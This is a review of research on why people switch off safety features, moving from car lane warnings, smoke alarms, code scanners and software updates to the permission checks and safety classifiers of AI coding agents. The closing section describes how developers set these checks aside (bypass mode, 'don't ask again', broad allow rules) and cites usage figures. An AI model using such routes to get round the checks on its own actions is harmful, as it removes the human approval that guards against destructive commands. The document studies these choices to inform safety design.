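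*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that annoyance is a main reason drivers give for turning warnings off. Lane warnings sound far more often than collision warnings in normal driving, partly because many people change lanes without signalling. *Study* (2017), radio station WTOP's report on the 2016 count, says some drivers complained of false alerts caused by unclear lane markings.

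Many of these warnings are technically correct. The car did cross the line, and cooking does produce particles, but the user was in no danger. A designer who counts only sensor errors will therefore underestimate how many false alarms users think they are getting. Code scanners have a similar problem when they report a real flaw that no attacker could reach.

Besides frequency, the two car warnings differ in how easily drivers can turn them off. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) notes that drivers could turn off most lane systems with one button, unlike front crash systems. In the Volvo XC90, where turning off lane-keeping took several steps through a menu, 86% of drivers had it on. Drivers may also have judged correctly which feature was more useful. Cox and colleagues cite studies in which collision warning with automatic braking cut front-to-rear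 crashes by up to half, while lane warnings cut lane-departure crashes by only 3% to 11%.

The rise from 51% to 87% also suggests that the frequency of warnings alone may not explain whether drivers keep a system on. By 2023, nearly all the lane systems could steer or brake the car back into its lane, more of them vibrated instead of beeping, and about half could be turned off only through a menu. IIHS credits these changes, along with wider acceptance of the technology. It doesn't report that the systems warned drivers less often.

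### Frequency and cost

These studies link disconnection to false and unwanted alarms, but they offer almost no evidence that misses lead people to switch a feature off. That makes sense if people watch more closely after a miss, as they did in the student experiment. Disconnecting an alarm would stop the false alarms, but after a miss it would only remove whatever protection remained. People who lose confidence because of a miss might buy a different product instead, and a survey of batteries or dashboard settings wouldn't show that the miss was the reason.

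The case that frequent interruptions drive people away is strongest for smoke alarms, where minor interruptions led people to disconnect a device that could save their lives. But how disruptive each interruption is also matters. Speed warnings show this most clearly, because a driver can receive the same warning as a symbol or as a symbol with a sound. In the 2023 count, Cox and colleagues found the visual warning on in 70% of vehicles that had one, but the sound on in only 14% of those that offered it. Both respond to the same event, so frequency alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Some of the gap may reflect drivers who never turned on the optional sound.

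There is stronger evidence that people abandon warning systems over frequent false alarms than over highly disruptive ones, but only because researchers have studied many alarms that cause little disruption and hardly any that cause a lot. A smoke alarm that sounds during dinner wastes a minute, a lane warning is over in seconds, and nobody in these studies lost a night's work to a single false alarm.

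## Why can one costly failure outweigh many quiet successes, and when should it?

Research on risk and learning suggests several reasons why one costly failure, such as a false alarm that ruins a night's work, might outweigh months of good service, and why people might drop a feature that has never failed them. Whether they would be right to drop it depends mostly on how much harm a failure would do and how much they already know about the feature.

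### Prevented harms are hard to see

When a safety classifier blocks a harmless command, the developer loses time and knows why, but if the command would have deleted a database, the database just stays intact. The developer sees only a blocked command in both cases, and has to work out what it would have done to tell them apart. Developers who don't check will probably mistake some correct blocks for false alarms, so the classifier will seem less precise than it is.

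Browser certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot verify a website's identity, are an extreme case. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, concluded that practically all of these warnings were false alarms and found no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm. The average user knew them only as an annoyance. But attackers rarely triggered the warnings because they preferred to run fake sites without certificates, which produced no warning. The warnings may therefore have discouraged one kind of attack without ever giving users a correct alarm.

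Because a safety feature's benefits are invisible, users have little to weigh against a failure. A developer who has used a classifier for a year may remember the one night they lost to a failure and none of the problems it prevented, even if there were several. But invisible benefits can't explain on their own why someone abandons the feature after a failure, because they were just as invisible the day before.

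### When the protector does the damage

People may also react more strongly to harm from a safety product than to the same harm from another source. Psychologists call this betrayal aversion, a strong dislike of having one's trust violated. In 2003, Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. The driver of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. Over two-thirds of participants chose the first car, according to *Moral heuristics* (Sunstein, 2005). In 10,000 serious accidents, about 200 drivers would die in the first car and 101 in the second, so these participants accepted 99 extra deaths to avoid one caused by an airbag.

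They had not misread the numbers. When Koehler and Gershoff offered a plain choice between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, people picked the lower one. The researchers also ran similar studies with vaccines and smoke alarms.

Sunstein thinks people are following a rule to punish betrayals of trust. The rule works well for babysitters and security guards, but an airbag is only a product, and a buyer should choose whichever one lowers the total risk. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) replied in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* that avoiding betrayal by a safety product may be reasonable. One possible defence is that dying because of an airbag is worse than dying because of a crash, but it would have to be about 100 times worse to justify choosing the first car.

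Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, found that people's aversion to betrayal by a safety product was weaker when the product failed to act than when it did the damage itself. According to Time magazine, the airbag in this experiment could either kill the driver with its force or fail to open. People were more likely to choose the riskier car when the danger was the airbag's force. Pictures of the risks and positive imagery also weakened the aversion.

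A classifier that misses a dangerous command is like an airbag that fails to open, while one that corrupts data by stopping an agent halfway through moving a database is closer to an airbag that kills. An ordinary false alarm is not quite a betrayal in this sense, because it wastes time rather than causing the damage the feature was meant to prevent. If betrayal aversion applies to AI products, it should therefore be strongest when a feature destroys the work it was supposed to protect.

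In the airbag experiments, people chose between cars from written descriptions, before anything had gone wrong for them. Both cars had airbags, so nobody was deciding whether to go without one. Their choice is closer to that of a deployer who hears that one provider's classifier corrupted a customer's data and then picks a rival with weaker protection. The experiments are weaker evidence about a developer who has used a feature for months and then loses a night's work because of it.

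Betrayal aversion also varies between people, at least when another person does the betraying. Researchers often study it with a trust game, in which one player risks money and the other can share the proceeds or keep most of them. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe an experiment in which participants would take the risk only if at least 54% of partners were trustworthy, but would accept a lottery with the same payoffs at a 37% chance of winning. They add that a later study only partly replicated this. Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, compared the odds that each of 56 participants from university economics courses required from a person and from chance. About 45% required better odds from a person, 32% required better odds from chance, and 23% treated the two alike.

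Whether people will find out about a betrayal also matters. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, another trust experiment, reports that people invested about a third less when they might learn that their partner had betrayed them, although the probability of betrayal was the same. If people respond to products similarly, a failure that the user can trace to the feature will do more damage than one easily blamed on something else.

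### The hot stove effect

A failure can also have a lasting effect on people it doesn't upset, because once they stop using a feature, they stop learning about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

One costly failure can outweigh many quiet successes because people repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. Someone who overrates a feature keeps using it, sees its faults and corrects the mistake. But someone who underrates it switches it off and never sees the evidence that would change their mind, so the underestimate remains.

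Suppose 1,000 developers start using a feature that has a 1% chance each month of causing a costly failure, and each switches it off after the first one. After a year, about 114 have left. They used the feature for a little over six months on average and each saw one failure, so their own experience suggests a monthly failure rate of about 16%. The other 886 have seen no failures and may think the rate is close to zero, but they will learn otherwise if they keep using it. If all 1,000 pooled their records, they would find the true rate of 1%.

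All 114 in this example can stay calm, describe their own experience accurately, and still be wrong about the feature. They have no reason to suspect that they are wrong. This also makes complaints from former users a poor guide to how often a feature fails, since every former user in this example has had a failure.

This can happen even when people don't abandon a feature completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who use a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. A developer who keeps the classifier for one project and removes it from four others still learns about it, but more slowly.

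The hot stove effect explains why people don't return to a safety feature they have abandoned, but not why they abandoned it. After switching off a classifier, a developer mostly sees work go smoothly. This is misleading evidence that the classifier wasn't needed, because dangerous acts are rare.

### Experience can make a danger seem smaller

If one action in 100,000 is dangerous and an agent takes 200 actions a day, a developer will wait an average of 500 working days for the first dangerous one. About 60% of developers would see none in a working year. With a 0.4% false-positive rate, each of them would also see about 200 false alarms that year. These developers could decide that the feature is a waste of time even if it never had a serious failure.

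Laboratory research on how people learn about risk supports this. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared people who read the odds with people who learned them by trying the options. Those who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who learned from experience chose as if rare events were less likely than they were, partly because many of them had seen few or none. Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005), in *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response*, applied the same idea to rare terrorist attacks and concluded that personal experience makes people less sensitive to the danger.

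Experience does not always have this effect. In *On the impact of experience on probability weighting in decisions*, participants made 60 choices such as one between 59 points for certain and a gamble that paid 60 points 98% of the time and 10 points otherwise. Both options are worth 59 points on average, but the gamble usually pays one point more and occasionally pays 49 fewer. Each option also carried a small random deduction. Participants came to prefer the gamble only when the two deductions were related so that it usually came out ahead, and not when the deductions hid its small advantage.

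Switching off a safety feature is a similar gamble. It saves a little time on most days and occasionally leads to a disaster. The experiment suggests that people will increasingly take this gamble when the time saved is easy to see, as it is when every false alarm stops the work and displays the classifier's name. They may be less likely to switch off a feature that adds a few seconds to a process whose length already varies, even if it wastes as much time in total.

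Telling people the odds may not help. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016) cites field studies in which people took more risks after learning how common a rare hazard was. A provider that announces "only one action in 100,000 is dangerous" could persuade developers that they don't need the feature. The effect of information can also fade with experience. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (2020), people who knew about automatic security updates at first installed fewer updates by hand, but experience eliminated the difference.

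Costly failures are also rare events, so people who learn from experience will probably pay little attention to the possibility that a feature will ruin a night's work before it happens. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that after a rare event, people's choices shifted as if it had become more likely to happen again. If developers react the same way, they are most likely to switch the feature off in the days after a failure. The fear should fade if they keep using the feature, but the hot stove effect can make this temporary reaction permanent if they stop.

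The reason a developer gives for abandoning a safety feature may also differ from the real cause. *The effect of unpleasant experiences on evaluation and behavior* reports that rare, extreme experiences affect people's evaluations more than their decisions, which depend more on what usually happens. A developer who switched off a classifier because of 200 small interruptions might therefore tell an interviewer about a single costly failure. Interviews and complaints could make such failures look more important than they are.

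### When a feature is worth keeping

None of these mechanisms shows that abandonment is a mistake. A feature is worth keeping if

*harm prevented > (number of false alarms × average cost of each) + upkeep*

Upkeep is the money and time spent on the feature when it raises no alarm, such as computing fees and the hours spent maintaining its rules. The harm prevented should include only harm that nothing else would have stopped. If the feature prevents the deletion of a database that the team could have restored from a backup in an hour, it has saved only that hour.

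A hypothetical classifier reviews 100,000 actions, about two years of work for one developer's agent. One action is dangerous and would cost $20,000. The classifier has an 83% chance of catching it, so it prevents an expected loss of $16,600. It also raises about 400 false alarms. If the classifier costs nothing to maintain, whether it saves money overall depends only on how much each false alarm costs.

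| Cost of one false alarm | Cost of 400 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $40 | $16,560 |
| $20 | $8,000 | $8,600 |
| $50 | $20,000 | –$3,400 |

The break-even point is $41.50. Below that, the classifier pays for itself even though it raises about 480 false alarms for every correct one. Low precision alone therefore doesn't show that a feature should be removed. An alarm that is nearly always wrong can be worth keeping if it takes seconds to dismiss and the rare correct one prevents a large loss.

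The same calculation shows how expensive one failure must be to change the answer. Suppose 399 of the false alarms cost $20 each and the other ruins an overnight run worth $800. The total is $8,780, and the classifier is still clearly worth having. That one false alarm would have to cost more than $8,620 to push the total past the break-even point of $16,600. But if the other 399 cost $40 each, they add up to $15,960, and the $800 loss brings the total to $16,760. A developer who abandons the classifier at that point may blame the lost night, but most of the cost came from ordinary interruptions.

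Users often know least about the number that matters most, which is the rate of dangerous acts. If a dangerous act happens once in a million actions instead of once in 100,000, the break-even cost of a false alarm falls from $41.50 to $4.15. A few months of work isn't enough for a single developer to tell these two rates apart. The calculation also treats a certain loss of $200 and a 1% chance of losing $20,000 as equal, which might suit a large company but not a freelancer whom a $20,000 loss would bankrupt.

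### How much one failure should change an estimate

A failure is also evidence about how often the feature will fail in future. A user can calculate how much to change their estimate by expressing their belief as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(1, 99) represents a belief about as strong as one based on 100 months of records, 1 with a costly failure and 99 without. The estimated monthly chance of a failure is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or 1%. Each new month with a failure adds 1 to the first number, and each month without one adds 1 to the second.

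| User | Belief before | Estimate before | Estimate after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2 ÷ 101, about 2% |
| Same user after 400 months without a costly failure | Beta(1, 499) | 0.2% | 2 ÷ 501, about 0.4% |
| New user who is much less sure | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 1.1 ÷ 11, or 10% |

The failure roughly doubles the estimate in the first two rows, but after the long quiet record it adds only 0.2 percentage points. The third user starts with the same 1% estimate as the first but is much less confident in it, so one failure multiplies the estimate by ten. A strong reaction from someone who knows little about a new product can therefore be reasonable.

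Whether a new estimate justifies switching the feature off depends on the cost of another failure. With false alarms at $20 each, the invented classifier has a net benefit of about $344 a month for a developer whose agent takes 4,000 actions a month. Suppose costly failures occur in addition to those false alarms and cost $800 each. A 2% monthly chance of one then adds an expected cost of $16 a month, and even the very unsure user's 10% adds only $80. Both amounts are well below $344, so none of the three users should switch the classifier off because of one lost night.

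If a failure costs $20,000, for example because an interrupted job corrupts customer data, the answer changes for new users. At a 1% monthly chance of failure, the expected cost is $200 a month, and the classifier is still worth keeping. If a failure raises their estimate to about 2%, the expected cost is about $400, which exceeds the benefit. For a user with 400 quiet months behind them, the failure raises the expected cost only from $40 to $80, so they should stay. The same failure can therefore justify leaving for a new user but not for an experienced one. If accumulated friction explains why people leave, longtime users should instead leave more readily, because they have already put up with more.

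One developer would need more than 33 years to accumulate 400 quiet months, but 40 developers could do it in ten months. An organisation that keeps a shared record can therefore judge a failure more accurately than the person whose work it destroyed, as long as the developers use the feature in similar ways. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. If the provider has just updated the classifier, the quiet months were recorded on an older version, and the user should react more like a newcomer.

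### Who bears the harm?

Herley applied a similar condition to users' time to argue that people often have good reasons to reject security advice. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Even advice that prevented every attack would be worth following only if it took each user less than about one second a day. An estimated 0.37% of users a year fell for phishing, in which a fake website steals login details. At ten hours per victim, that averages 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long.

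Herley concludes that users who ignore such advice often understand the risk better than the experts. Users respond to what usually happens rather than to the worst case that experts warn about. Herley accepts that most security advice has some benefit and objects only that its burden on users is greater. The argument therefore depends on the figures, and would support dropping the invented classifier when a false alarm costs $50 but not when one costs $20.

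In Herley's examples, users also had little money at stake because banks refunded most fraud losses. Ignoring the advice saved users time, so it was rational for them, but it wasn't necessarily good for everyone. The phishing example holds regardless of who covered the losses, because following the advice took far more time than the attacks did. A safety feature on a coding agent can be different, because the damage it prevents may outweigh the time it takes.

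Suppose the developer using the invented classifier would bear only 10% of a $20,000 loss, with the rest falling on the employer and its customers. At $20 per false alarm, the classifier costs the developer $8,000 in lost time and saves them $1,660. Switching it off leaves the developer $6,340 better off and everyone else $14,940 worse off. The developer would have to bear about 48% of the loss for the classifier to be worth keeping for them. A developer can make this choice with accurate beliefs about the feature and no aversion to betrayal, so better information wouldn't change it.

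That is an argument for letting the deployer decide, and some evidence suggests that people judge safety products more calmly for someone else. In the 2011 experiments, Koehler and Gershoff found that people were more likely to pick the safer option when choosing for another person than for themselves. But an administrator who answers for security incidents but not for lost working time has the opposite bias. When a false alarm costs $50, the classifier leaves the organisation $3,400 worse off, yet this administrator sees $16,600 of prevented losses and no costs. If those figures are right, developers who bypass the feature save the organisation money.

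## Why do developers stop using security tools?

Static analysis tools, which scan code for faults without running it, are the best-studied precedent for abandoned AI safety features, because researchers have spent years asking developers why they ignore or drop the tools. Like safety classifiers, these scanners look for problems that are rare, so many of their warnings are wrong. But a scanner usually just lists its warnings, so a false alarm only takes up the time a developer spends investigating it, while a false alarm from a classifier can halt an agent overnight.

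### What developers complain about

In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 16 professional developers at a large company and four graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought static analysis tools were worth using. The researchers sorted the participants' comments by subject and counted how many people had said something good or bad about each subject.

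| Subject | People with positive comments | People with negative comments |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 10 | 19 |
| Customising the tool | 3 | 17 |
| Fit with the developer's workflow | 7 | 15 |
| Output, including false positives | 7 | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 7 | 9 |

The most common complaint was that warnings didn't explain what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. Complaints about the tools' output included false positives and long, disorganised lists of warnings. Some participants said they would mind false positives less if the tool presented its results better.

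The experience of one participant, whom Johnson and colleagues call Susie, fits the accumulated-friction hypothesis. She installed a scanner called FindBugs and felt productive at first. After a while, she grew tired of searching for the warnings and interpreting them, and went back to checking her code by hand, although this was more work. Nothing in particular had gone wrong. Twenty interviews can't show how common such experiences are, and some participants had helped build scanners themselves.

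Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 replied. Respondents ranked up to five problems with scanners from a list of 15. The biggest problem was that the wrong checks were on by default, followed by unclear warning messages and then false positives. Missed faults came second to last.

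*Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024), a review of 89 papers on scanners that look for security flaws, found that false positives were the problem mentioned most often. Over two-thirds of the papers mentioned them, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common problem. Other problems included setup that took hours, having to fix each fault by hand and disruption to the developer's workflow.

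These rankings differ partly because they count different things. A paper that mentions false positives in one sentence counts as much in the review as a paper devoted to them. Developers may also disagree about what a false positive is. Some of the Microsoft developers were annoyed by default checks that enforced a naming convention or flagged spelling mistakes in comments. Like many lane warnings, these can be technically correct but unwanted, so one developer might call them false positives while another might blame the default settings.

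### The first few reports

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes the experience of the team behind Coverity, a commercial scanner with about 700 customers at the end of 2009. The team found that when more than 30% of a scanner's reports were false, people could easily start to ignore it and overlook real bugs among the false reports. As they lost trust, they also began to dismiss complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered their trust further. The team aimed to keep false reports below 20% for its established checks, and usually chose fewer false reports over finding more bugs when it couldn't do both.

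These percentages are shares of the scanner's reports, so a limit of 30% means a precision of at least 70%. The classifier in the earlier worked example had a precision of about 18%, so by Coverity's standard developers would soon ignore it.

The order of the reports also mattered. Coverity sold its scanner through trials in which an engineer ran it on a customer's code and presented the results within hours, with no time to remove the bad ones. Customers tended to write off the tool if the first few reports were false, and the team guessed that three false reports were enough.

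Even a good scanner's first three reports will sometimes all be false. If 30% of reports are false and the errors are independent, this happens to about 3% of new users. With the classifier from the worked example, it would happen to about 54%. Those users have the same product as everyone else, but if they reject it, they won't learn that it is better than their first reports suggested, because of the hot stove effect.

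The Coverity account also suggests that one false positive can do unusual damage if it makes the scanner look stupid. An expensive tool needs a supporter with influence inside the customer's company, and that person often has rivals. An obviously foolish report gives the rivals a joke to use against both the tool and its supporter. The embarrassment may matter more to the supporter than the few minutes spent on the report.

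A single miss could also lose a sale. Customers who had just suffered from a serious bug were the easiest to win over if the scanner found that bug. If it didn't, the hundreds of other bugs it found made no difference. Microsoft's developers may have ranked missed faults so low because they rarely learned about them, whereas these customers already knew which bug to look for.

The account also includes the kind of costly failure that the single-failure hypothesis describes. A large customer called to ask why running the scanner meant having to reinstall the operating system. An early version of Coverity had misread a folder name and moved to the top level of the machine, where a routine command to clear temporary files deleted everything. The team replaced the method that caused this but doesn't say whether the customer kept using the scanner.

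The 30% and three-report figures come from one company's experience, not a controlled study. A sales trial shows whether people adopt a tool rather than whether they later abandon it, so the evidence about first reports applies best to developers trying a safety feature for the first time.

### Why some developers tolerate false alarms

O'Callahan (2017) observed in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* that some communities of developers had become willing to put up with many false alarms. When he was a graduate student working on static analysis tools, the conventional wisdom was that they needed a low false-positive rate.

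Smart contract developers may be one group that stops using security tools. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and can move money automatically. Their code can't be changed once in use, so a missed flaw may be very expensive. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) reports tests of six scanners on 653 real contracts and a survey of 150 developers, auditors and others who work with such contracts. The two scanners that most participants had used performed very differently in a test for reentrancy, a flaw that lets an attacker withdraw money repeatedly before the contract updates its records.

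| | Slither | Mythril |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who had used it | 77% | 51% |
| Safe contracts wrongly flagged | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| Vulnerable contracts missed | 1.1% | 80.0% |
| Average time per contract | 1.3 seconds | 12 minutes |

Slither was more popular even though it raised more false alarms. It also missed almost nothing and finished in about a second, which could make the false alarms easier to accept. Abdelaziz and colleagues attribute its popularity to its speed, active maintenance and broad coverage. However, the popularity figures include everyone who had ever used each scanner, and some of them may have stopped.

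Slither's warnings would also be less reliable in everyday use. About half of the contracts in this test were vulnerable, and about 85% of Slither's warnings were correct. If only 5% of contracts were vulnerable and Slither's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 23% of its warnings would be correct.

The participants didn't fully trust their scanners. About 71% said a high false-positive rate lowered their confidence, and 65% said the same about missing explanations. A third had ignored warnings because of false positives and 19% because of unclear explanations, while 35% said they never ignored a warning. Yet 55% used scanners for more than three-quarters of their work. Many seem to have dealt with their doubts by checking serious warnings themselves rather than dropping the tool.

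This evidence comes from a survey of people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Abdelaziz and colleagues kept only 150 of the 347 completed responses after checking for quality and relevant experience. People who had given up on scanners may also have been less likely to take part.

None of the 150 survey respondents reported using a scanner based on machine learning, so the survey can't show whether developers abandon such scanners more readily than conventional ones. Abdelaziz and colleagues suggest that few of these tools were ready for practical use, that they were hard to fit into existing work, and that people doubted the tools' explanations.

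Developers may have little patience with any scanner because it may keep making the same kind of mistake. Coverity kept a record of which reports a user had marked as false, but that isn't the same as learning to avoid similar errors. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) reviewed 55 studies and found no system that improved its later analysis by using engineers' decisions to dismiss or confirm warnings. Some participants in Reich and colleagues' experiments assumed that algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and they would mostly have been right about these tools.

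### When developers reject correct warnings

Developers also reject correct warnings, so better precision would not solve the whole problem. Customers often dismissed serious bugs that Coverity's team showed them. One customer said that the program would crash and someone would call. Others said that the faulty code belonged to another company or that its author had left years ago. The team concluded that developers often don't care about a bug if they won't suffer from it, much like the developer in the earlier example who bears only 10% of a loss.

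Other customers insisted that correct reports were wrong. One programmer mistakenly argued that the language allowed a program to write just past the end of a block of memory. People who didn't understand a report tended to label it false instead of investigating, so Coverity abandoned some checks that were likely to produce confusing reports. For many years it didn't report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The scanner could find these errors without much difficulty, but the team couldn't explain them to many of its users.

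Finding more bugs could make customers less willing to upgrade a scanner. At one company, Coverity found about 2,400 errors and staff fixed about 1,200 of them. A newer version then reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the team's progress seemed to have vanished and that the old version had missed so many errors. Some customers never upgraded, and several large companies upgraded and then went back to the old version, so they kept scanning their code but with less protection.

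The Microsoft survey is unusual in having asked people who had stopped using scanners why they did so. Only 9% of respondents had stopped, or about 34 people. Christakis and Bird report three main reasons:

| Reason for stopping | Share of those who stopped |
|---|---|
| Their team no longer required a scanner | 24% |
| They couldn't find one that met their needs | 21% |
| They moved to a team or company that didn't use one | 18% |

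About half of those who couldn't find a suitable scanner blamed their programming language. Christakis and Bird conclude that high false-positive rates lead to disuse, but false positives are not among these three reasons. They could be among the reasons given by the remaining 37%. They could also lead people to leave a scanner running without reading its reports, and those people might not say they had stopped using it. One respondent wrote that many people ignored their team's scanner because of its false positives. The true rate of abandonment was therefore probably higher than 9%.

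Neither the single-failure hypothesis nor the accumulated-friction hypothesis explains why someone stops using a scanner after changing jobs. A change in team policy may be a response to complaints, but it can lead a developer to stop using a tool without having had a bad experience. In *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management*, Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2026) reviewed 57 studies of people who deal with security flaws at work and found similar organisational problems. The most persistent obstacles were a lack of time and expertise, uncertainty about who was responsible, poorly coordinated processes, and tools that were hard to understand or integrate. A safety feature can therefore fall out of use because nobody is responsible for maintaining it.

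### What researchers know about abandonment over time

Most of this research records what developers say about scanners, not how long they keep using them. However, a review by Wadhams and colleagues describes a pattern of decline that appears in many papers. A team chooses a scanner and sets it up, the scanner needs more and more attention, and developers find it increasingly tiresome. Some papers suggest that people then use it less and less until it no longer serves its purpose. This supports the accumulated-friction hypothesis, but the review counts how many papers mention each problem, not how many developers stopped using a scanner or what happened just before they stopped.

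Wadhams and colleagues also describe false alarms that lead a developer to spend hours tracing a fault that doesn't exist. They link the wasted time to frustration and lower trust. They don't compare developers who had this experience with developers who lost the same number of hours to many smaller false alarms, a comparison that would distinguish between the two hypotheses.

Even research on keeping scanners in use may not measure whether developers keep using them. In *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*, Wadhams (2024) tried sending a scanner's warnings to the software a team already used to track its work. Developers said this made them more willing to use the scanner. But willingness soon after a change is weak evidence of what people will do a year later, especially since Susie also liked her scanner at first.

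Kholoosi and colleagues found that relatively few studies had evaluated specific tools in companies, and that most of the evidence was guidelines, recommendations and lessons learned. They note that without evidence from practitioners, it is hard to tell whether a tool that does well in tests ends up disabled because it produces too many useless alerts. They call for evaluations that measure a tool's lasting effect on people's work as well as its technical performance.

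### After one bad software update

The closest evidence on single failures comes from research on software updates. Like a safety classifier, an update can prevent harm without the user noticing, and a bad one can disrupt work immediately. *Betrayed By Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014) reports interviews with 37 graduate students in non-technical fields who used Windows 7. The researchers described situations to the students, such as a prompt to restart a web browser in the middle of a task, and asked them what they would do and whether anything similar had happened to them.

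One participant installed a new version of iTunes and found that she could no longer manage the songs on her old iPod. After that, she refused all iTunes updates because she was "mad at them". Others became wary after version 11 changed the layout without warning. Refusing updates put computers at risk, since an earlier iTunes update had fixed 163 security flaws, but participants thought of iTunes as a music player and didn't connect its updates with security.

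Lauren's story illustrates what the single-failure hypothesis predicts. The failure was unrelated to security, but she rejected later security fixes because they were bundled with features she disliked. The same could happen to an AI provider that releases a better safety classifier with an unpopular product change.

But Lauren also ignored updates to Java, software that other programs need in order to run, because she didn't know why she needed it and was angry about the constant update requests. Shortly before the interviews, Java had four security updates in six weeks, instead of the usual one every two months or so. Another participant deleted Java and threatened to delete it again if another update request appeared. The same person can evidently abandon one product after a single failure and another because of repeated interruptions.

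Some participants decided against updating software without having had a bad experience themselves. Chris, for example, decided not to update iTunes after reading other people's complaints. A costly failure could therefore also deter people it never affected, and a study that looked only at users who had experienced a failure would miss them.

Vaniea and colleagues conclude from interviews that people are much less likely to install future updates after a bad experience. The interviews show that this happens, but not how often. The researchers don't report how many participants had a bad update or how many of those then refused others, and they had no comparison group. People who were annoyed by an update but kept installing later ones may also have had less to say about it in an interview.

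People may also be wrong about whether they have stopped updating. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) found that 28 of 37 participants misunderstood what was happening on their computers, and that more than half couldn't manage them as they intended. People may therefore still be getting automatic updates after deciding to stop, or may wrongly believe they are protected.

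## How do developers set aside the permission checks of AI coding agents?

Companies that supply coding agents can count how often developers set aside permission checks, because their products record which commands people approve and which settings they change. Researchers who study code scanners, by contrast, mostly have to ask developers whether they still use the scanners. The counts published in 2026 show that many developers have stopped their agent from asking permission or approve nearly everything it asks to do, but they give much less evidence of why.

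### How an agent asks, and how to stop it asking

Before a coding agent can run a command, the program around it compares the command with a set of rules. A rule can allow the command, forbid it or require the developer's approval, in which case work stops until the developer answers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions never need approval, such as reading files and searching text, which can't change anything.

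The most drastic way to stop permission prompts is Claude Code's bypass mode, which a developer can turn on with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends this mode only for isolated, disposable containers or virtual machines. A project's settings file can't turn it on, so opening someone else's code doesn't put a developer in bypass mode.

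A developer can also answer a prompt with "don't ask again", or write a standing rule for a whole class of commands, like the "python" rule described earlier. Other products let the developer approve everything in a session in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of these designs, warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent may do. The flag for bypass mode includes the word "dangerously" as a warning, but "don't ask again" appears just when the developer wants to get on with the work.

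A sandbox is a safer way to reduce permission prompts. The same survey cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But bypass mode needs no upkeep, whereas Anthropic concedes that sandboxes need a lot, because the developer has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

### How common it is

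Anthropic published the most detailed figures in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would default to auto mode on most plans. In auto mode, a classifier answers most permission prompts, so the figures mainly describe how people behaved before that change.

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users approved | 61% |
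| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

Anthropic takes the gap between the first two rows as a sign that people think about plans but click through prompts. However, a plan also gives them more to object to. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. So even people who read every prompt would probably reject more plans than commands.

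The approval rate was 93% in Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode. The rise to 97% could mean that users became less attentive, or that the agent became less likely to propose actions they would refuse.

The figure for users with a handmade allow rule is from June 2026, when it was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are harmless, such as one that lets the agent run a code formatter. But Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for a programming language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It doesn't say whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule let nearly anything through. If not, about a quarter of all users did.

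The last two rows are also hard to interpret. Someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a command that runs tests counts towards the 62% as much as someone who works in bypass mode all day. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may also have run in disposable containers.

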